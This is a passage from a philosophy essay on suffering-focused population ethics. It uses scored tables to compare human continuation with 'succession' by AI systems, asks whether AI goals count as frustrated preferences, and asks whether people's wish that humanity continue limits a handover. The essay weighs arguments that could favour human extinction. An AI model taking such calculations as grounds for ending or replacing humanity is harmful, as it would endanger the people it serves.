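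In another experiment, each model chose which question to answer in each of 900 pairs. Nearly all the models most liked questions that would lead them to write what they write when free to choose, which is mostly contemplative essays. They tended to avoid questions that asked for ethical judgments or product recommendations. A model would typically choose its most preferred type of question over its least preferred 97% of the time. More capable models had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Wang and colleagues argue that developers did not obviously train models to have many of these preferences, since companies have good reason to want AI systems that will do tedious work.

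These results are good evidence that language models have some stable dispositions to choose. On the action account, those dispositions may be enough for preferences. On the planning account, we would also need to know whether an internal representation of a goal produces the choices. The results don't settle whether models have preferences on the feeling account, and Wang and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences or moral status. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) treats preferences as a guide to AI welfare, but it assumes a link between satisfying preferences and welfare that a record of choices can't establish.

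Choosing one option also doesn't show that getting the other would have been frustrating. Someone who picks tea over coffee may be happy with coffee. If a model chooses metaphors over Roman numerals, we can't tell whether a day of Roman numerals would leave it with an unmet preference or just its second choice.

### Counting unmet goals

The table shows each future's value under antifrustrationism, depending on how many unmet AI goals count. Each goal that counts has the same weight as one unit of human frustration.

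| Unmet AI goals that count | Continuation | Contented succession | Non-sentient succession |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −300 | −80 | −80 |
| 100 | −300 | −80 | −180 |
| 220 | −300 | −80 | −300 |
| 400 | −300 | −80 | −480 |

With the original 100 unmet goals, Non-sentient succession ranks below Contented succession but above Continuation. With more than 220 unmet goals, it ranks last.

Someone who is unsure which account of desire is right could multiply the unmet goals by the probability that they count. At a probability of 30%, the 100 goals lower the expected value of Non-sentient succession by 30, to −110, and it would fall below Continuation only with more than 733 unmet goals. This method treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts, which some philosophers reject.

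The table also counts unmet AI goals only for the non-sentient successors, but future humans would surely use AI systems with unmet goals too, and contented successors might. If the goals of unfeeling machines count, they count in every future. If the AI systems in Continuation have 150 unmet goals, for example, Continuation scores −450, and Non-sentient succession ranks below it only with more than 370 unmet goals.

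### Endless goals, copies and goals that are easy to meet

A paperclip maximiser's goal has no upper limit, so it is hard to say how frustrated it is. If the system wants as many paperclips as it can make, its goal is fully met once it has used all the matter within reach. If it has a separate wish for each paperclip in an endless series, infinitely many of those wishes fail whatever it does. Non-sentient succession would then be infinitely bad, and a trillion more paperclips would not improve it. But one person who wanted to live for ever, with a separate wish for each further year, would make Continuation infinitely bad as well, so adding up frustration could no longer rank the two.

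We could avoid infinite totals by giving later paperclips less weight. If the first trillion were worth 50 units and each further trillion half as much as the one before, the whole series would be worth 100 units, and three trillion paperclips would leave only 12.5 units unmet. But we may not be able to tell from the system's choices whether this scale is right. As Mazeika and colleagues explain, preferences between outcomes determine the order of their values but not the distances between them. A system that always prefers more paperclips would make the same choices whether the series was worth 100 units or a billion. We could learn more about the distances from which gambles it would accept, but we still wouldn't know how one of its units compares with one of ours.

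Another problem is that copying a system can multiply the number of unmet goals. If we make two exact copies of a system with 100 unmet goals, the total rises to 300, and Non-sentient succession drops to −380, below Continuation. A paperclip maximiser could give antifrustrationists a stronger reason to make paperclips by copying itself a billion times. Counting a goal once for each separate agent that has it is better than counting it only once overall, which would count the wish that humanity survive only once, although 8 billion people may share it. Three computers that run the same program in step, as a safeguard against breakdowns, are plausibly one agent, but copies that go on to run different ports and form their own memories are not.

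Designers could also build successors whose goals are easy to meet. A machine that wants only that two and two make four will never be frustrated. Like the wish that Kate got from her pill, these goals add nothing good or bad, so the score for Non-sentient succession is again −80, the same as for Contented succession. Designing a machine with these goals from the start would not override any earlier wish, as drugging people would.

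Machines like that couldn't run a port, but useful systems could have conditional goals. The port's system could aim to unload ships as fast as the weather allows, so a storm would not frustrate its goal. An assistant could aim to finish a task unless its user cancels it. Conflicts between systems are harder to avoid. If one system wants to buy a ship for at most $90 million and another wants to sell it for at least $100 million, at least one of them will fail. Both could succeed if each wanted only the price that fair bargaining produced.

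Even then, the successors would fail to achieve some goals through error. Suppose they attempt a trillion tasks a year, fail at one in a billion, and each failure counts for 0.001 units. That adds one unit of frustration a year. If Continuation's 300 units are spread over ten generations of 30 years, it also adds one unit a year. After 300 years, Non-sentient succession would total −380, including the 80 units for the wish that humanity survive, and Continuation −300. Halving the error rate would bring Non-sentient succession to −230 and put it ahead. The 80 units are counted only once, so the longer the future lasts, the more the ranking depends on how often people and machines fail to get what they want and on how much each failure counts.

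## Can the other three views give weight to people's wish that humanity continue?

Tranquilism, weak negative views and lexical-threshold views rank futures by what people feel, so the 80 units of frustrated wish in the running example have not affected their rankings. Someone who holds one of these views could still give the wish weight in four ways: by counting the distress people feel, by treating the wish as a separate value, by cooperating with those who have it, or by accepting duties that limit what anyone may do.

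### Distress in the last generation

So far we have assumed that people now alive feel the same in all three futures. But people who expect to be the last generation may suffer, and all three views count their suffering. The table shows how much more they would have to suffer in a succession before Continuation ranked above it.

| View | To rank above Non-sentient succession | To rank above Contented succession |
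|---|---:|---:|
| Weak negative, weight of 5 | none | 10 |
| Weak negative, weight of 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Weak negative, weight of 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Tranquilism | 130 | 130 |
| Lexical-threshold | 30, all of it extreme | 30, all of it extreme |

For a tranquilist, 130 units is a lot of suffering. If Continuation lasts ten more generations that suffer equally, each suffers 13 units. The last generation would have to suffer ten times that amount on top of whatever it would suffer anyway. Scheffler predicts "profound dismay", which makes some distress likely, but hardly that much. On a lexical-threshold view, sadness about the end of humanity makes no difference unless it becomes despair bad enough to cross the threshold.

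A smaller amount of distress could break the tranquilist tie between the two successions. If people minded being replaced less when they expected their successors to be happy, Contented succession would involve less distress and rank higher.

But distress depends on what people believe, not on whether humanity survives. If AI companies convinced everyone that babies were still being born in distant colonies, the distress would disappear even though the wish would still go unfulfilled. Gloor himself points out that we want the world to go well by our goals, not just to believe that it is.

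People can also be distressed by a handover that never happens. *On Matti Häyry's Exit Duty Generator* observes that knowing some people seriously advocate negative utilitarianism could make others suffer. This might give its advocates a reason to reform the theory or stop promoting it. But that is a reason to be careful about what one says in public, and it doesn't show that the theory is false.

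### Adding people's goals as a separate value

Gloor allows that people's goals may override tranquilism's ranking. He thinks that when we consider shrinking an existing population, its members' goals matter at least for reasons of cooperation, and perhaps in their own right.

If goals matter in their own right, weighing them against experiences requires an exchange rate. Let *r* be the number of units of suffering that are as bad as one unit of frustrated preference. A tranquilist who adds preferences in this way gets the following totals.

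| Exchange rate (*r*) | Either succession | Continuation, if only living people's preferences count | Continuation, if future people's preferences also count |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | −130 | −130 |
| 1 | −80 | −130 | −430 |
| 1.625 | −130 | −130 | −617.5 |
| 2 | −160 | −130 | −730 |

If only living people's preferences count, Continuation ranks first once the exchange rate *r* exceeds 1.625 (130/80). At a rate of 1, the wish would have to be stronger than 130 units instead of 80. But if future people's 300 units of frustration count too, Continuation ranks last at every rate, because adding preferences lowers its score more than the successions' scores.

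So a tranquilist who wants to rank Continuation first needs a reason to count only the preferences of the living. Gloor suggests that the living differ because they already have goals, whereas the goals of new people depend on whom we create. Someone might even deliberately create a person who would prefer infinite suffering to not existing, and it would be odd if that preference made creating them acceptable. He thinks tranquilism may supply the missing perspective for new beings.

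This is easier to defend than antifrustrationism restricted to the living, which implies that creating a billion people whose every wish fails makes nothing worse. A tranquilist who ignores those people's unfelt disappointments still counts every craving they have. Vinding similarly thinks death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated preferences it involves, not because sentience ends. He notes that someone who is never created has no unfinished projects.

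A tranquilist could instead count everyone's preferences and give credit for satisfied ones. If future people have 3,000 units of satisfied preferences, as we supposed earlier, and the exchange rate is 1, then Continuation ranks above Non-sentient succession once each satisfied unit offsets about 0.12 units of suffering. But the tranquilist would then have to give up the idea that creating beings who fare well is never good in itself, which is much of tranquilism's appeal in population ethics.

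On weak negative views that give suffering a weight below about 7.7, Continuation already ranks above Non-sentient succession, and the wish widens its lead. At a weight of 5, for example, Continuation scores 350 and Non-sentient succession scores 0. If *r* is 1 and only living people's preferences count, the wish lowers both successions by 400, so Continuation's lead over Non-sentient succession grows to 750. The wish also changes which outcome ranks first, because Contented succession drops from 400 to 0, below Continuation. At a weight of 10, Non-sentient succession ranks above Continuation if we ignore the wish. Counting the wish puts Continuation above Non-sentient succession once *r* exceeds 0.375, and above Contented succession once *r* exceeds 0.875.

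The ranking is much harder to change on a lexical-threshold view. If frustrated wishes count only alongside happiness and milder suffering, Continuation stays last because of its 30 units of extreme suffering, even if one unit of frustrated wishes is as bad as a million headaches. The ranking reverses only if frustrated wishes can outweigh extreme suffering, with each unit of them counting as more than 0.375 (30/80) units of extreme suffering. But then the disappointment of enough football fans could also outweigh a life of torture, and people adopt lexical-threshold views largely to avoid conclusions like that.

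We could give this status only to wishes that are central to someone's life, such as the botanist's hope for her seed bank. If these wishes make up a quarter of the 80 units, the rate would have to exceed 1.5. Even so, if enough people had such wishes thwarted, their combined loss would outweigh the torture.

Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) develops a mixed theory that gives special status to autonomy, the need to live by one's own will or reason. On this theory, frustrating someone's autonomy is as bad as making them suffer, while mere wants, such as a new smartphone every other year, don't count. The theory forbids ending humanity against its will. If everyone freely chose extinction, Häyry would consider the choice rational, though not a duty.

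The theory gives less support to the wish that humanity survive. A woman can run her own life whether or not there will be people in the year 3000, so most of the 80 units may have nothing to do with autonomy. Wanting to have children is a matter of autonomy, but Häyry thinks that because the children will suffer, would-be parents have a strong duty not to have them, unless further analysis overrides that duty. The theory therefore protects people from a forced ending, but it doesn't make a peaceful ending clearly worse than Continuation.

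### Cooperation with people who want humanity to continue

Someone who gives the wish no weight in itself may still need help from people who have it. Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups with different values may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one wins everything.

Suppose a campaign for a handover has a 10% chance of success. If it fails, Continuation follows with its 130 units of suffering, so the expected amount is 117. The campaigners could instead support humanity's survival in return for help with reducing suffering. If this cut suffering by 20%, 104 units would remain. A tranquilist who goes by expected amounts should accept any compromise that cuts suffering by a larger percentage than the campaign's chance of success, even before counting the harm that conflict over the handover might do.

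The same holds for extreme suffering on a lexical-threshold view that compares expected amounts. On a weak view with a weight of 10, a smaller concession is enough. Campaigning for Non-sentient succession has an expected value of −270, and Continuation would have the same value if its suffering were reduced by 3 units.

In these calculations, the strength of people's wish matters only because it affects what they will do. A small group that could block a handover gives the campaigners more reason to compromise than billions of people who could not.

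Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* makes a broader case for helping people with other values. In one of its examples, rival camps of text-editor enthusiasts at a fair face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do worse if both act selfishly. If the fair is held again next year, a camp that acts selfishly now can expect the other to remember. The prospect of meeting again is a good reason to cooperate during the decades before a handover, but a weaker one at the end, when no humans will be left to respond.

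*Population ethics without axiology*, a later essay by Gloor, describes a kind of cooperation that does not depend on getting anything in return. Its "minimal morality" is to respect other people's goals, while a more ambitious morality, such as a commitment to reducing suffering, guides us where those goals leave matters open. In the essay's example of a paradise in which someone will suffer a pinprick, minimal morality forbids ending the paradise and arguably even requires creating it if people who will exist anyway want it.

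That second claim could apply to a peaceful handover, because living people may want future generations even if nobody threatens their own lives. But minimal morality also gives possible people grounds for complaint. For instance, we should not create minds that will regret being born unless we can defend doing so as part of what is best for possible people. If humanity continues, there will be far more suffering than a pinprick, and some future people would probably have such complaints. The essay gives no formula for weighing these complaints against the wishes of the living, and acknowledges that the reach of minimal morality is fuzzy.

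### Duties that limit what anyone may do

A suffering-focused ranking of outcomes can also be combined with duties that apply whatever the outcome. The Center for Reducing Suffering considers a duty to do no harm, a right to autonomy, the rules that people would agree on if they had to live together, and an ethics of care, which responds to others on their own terms and takes their goals seriously. In his interview with Qureshi, Mogensen suggested that arguments for human extinction would, if anything, justify voluntary extinction.

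How strong the wish must be to rule out a forced handover depends on the duty. If people have an absolute right to refuse a handover, one person's refusal is enough, however mild. If the right gives way once enough is at stake, the amount of suffering a handover would prevent matters more than the strength of the wish. For example, a right that gives way only to prevent at least 500 units of suffering would rule out a forced handover that prevents 130.

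A peaceful handover, however, may not violate anyone's rights. Suppose everyone in the last generation freely decides not to have children, though many hope that others will. Their hope is disappointed, but they had no right to demand that others have children. So a duty to respect people's choices gives no weight to the 80 units in this case.

Duties also don't change the ranking of outcomes. A tranquilist might refuse to take part in a forced handover and still think the world would be better if humanity died out by accident. To change the ranking, we would have to count some wrongs as making an outcome worse in themselves, as the Center for Reducing Suffering suggests one could do with murder or betrayal. If governments had broken a promise to hold a vote on the handover, a tranquilist who counted that betrayal as worse than 130 units of suffering would rank Continuation first.

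### Principled additions or convenient ones?

A critic could say, with some reason, that Häyry has added whatever would block the conclusion that we have a duty to end all sentient life. He openly says that he introduces a theory based on needs to avoid this duty, and that he tests the theory against his own intuitions and adjusts it as he goes. He also posits that frustrated autonomy is as bad as suffering, without deriving this from anything more basic.

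Häyry can reply that he is using reflective equilibrium, the common method of revising principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. He also accepts conclusions that many people dislike, including the strong duty not to have children, so he isn't merely protecting common opinion.

The case for adding goals to tranquilism is stronger because it does not depend on extinction. People want to finish projects, help others and know the truth, and these goals often have little to do with ending a craving. Minimal morality also applies to questions other than extinction. For example, it forbids a hedonist to put someone in a pleasure machine against their will.

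Suffering-focused views aren't the only ones that need duties, either. Knutsson points out that traditional utilitarianism implies it would be right to kill everyone in a paradise without suffering if their replacements would be slightly happier in total. Traditional utilitarians therefore have as much reason as defenders of suffering-focused views to add a constraint against killing. It is not unusual to think that other things matter besides outcomes. In the 2020 survey of philosophers that the Center for Reducing Suffering cites, only 21% of respondents favoured consequentialism exclusively.

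A specific exchange rate is harder to defend than the general idea. Someone who chooses a rate of 2 because it puts Continuation first has only restated their preferred answer as a number. It would be better to ask people how much suffering they would accept in their own lives to ensure humanity's survival, and to set the rate from their answers before calculating the ranking. If people now alive would together accept more than 130 units of suffering, a tranquilist who counts only those people's goals would have an independent reason to rank Continuation first.

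The method works less well for a lexical-threshold view. Some people have endured torture for a cause, which suggests that a person can judge a wish to outweigh their own extreme suffering. But in Continuation, future people would bear the suffering, and nobody can ask them beforehand whether they accept it.
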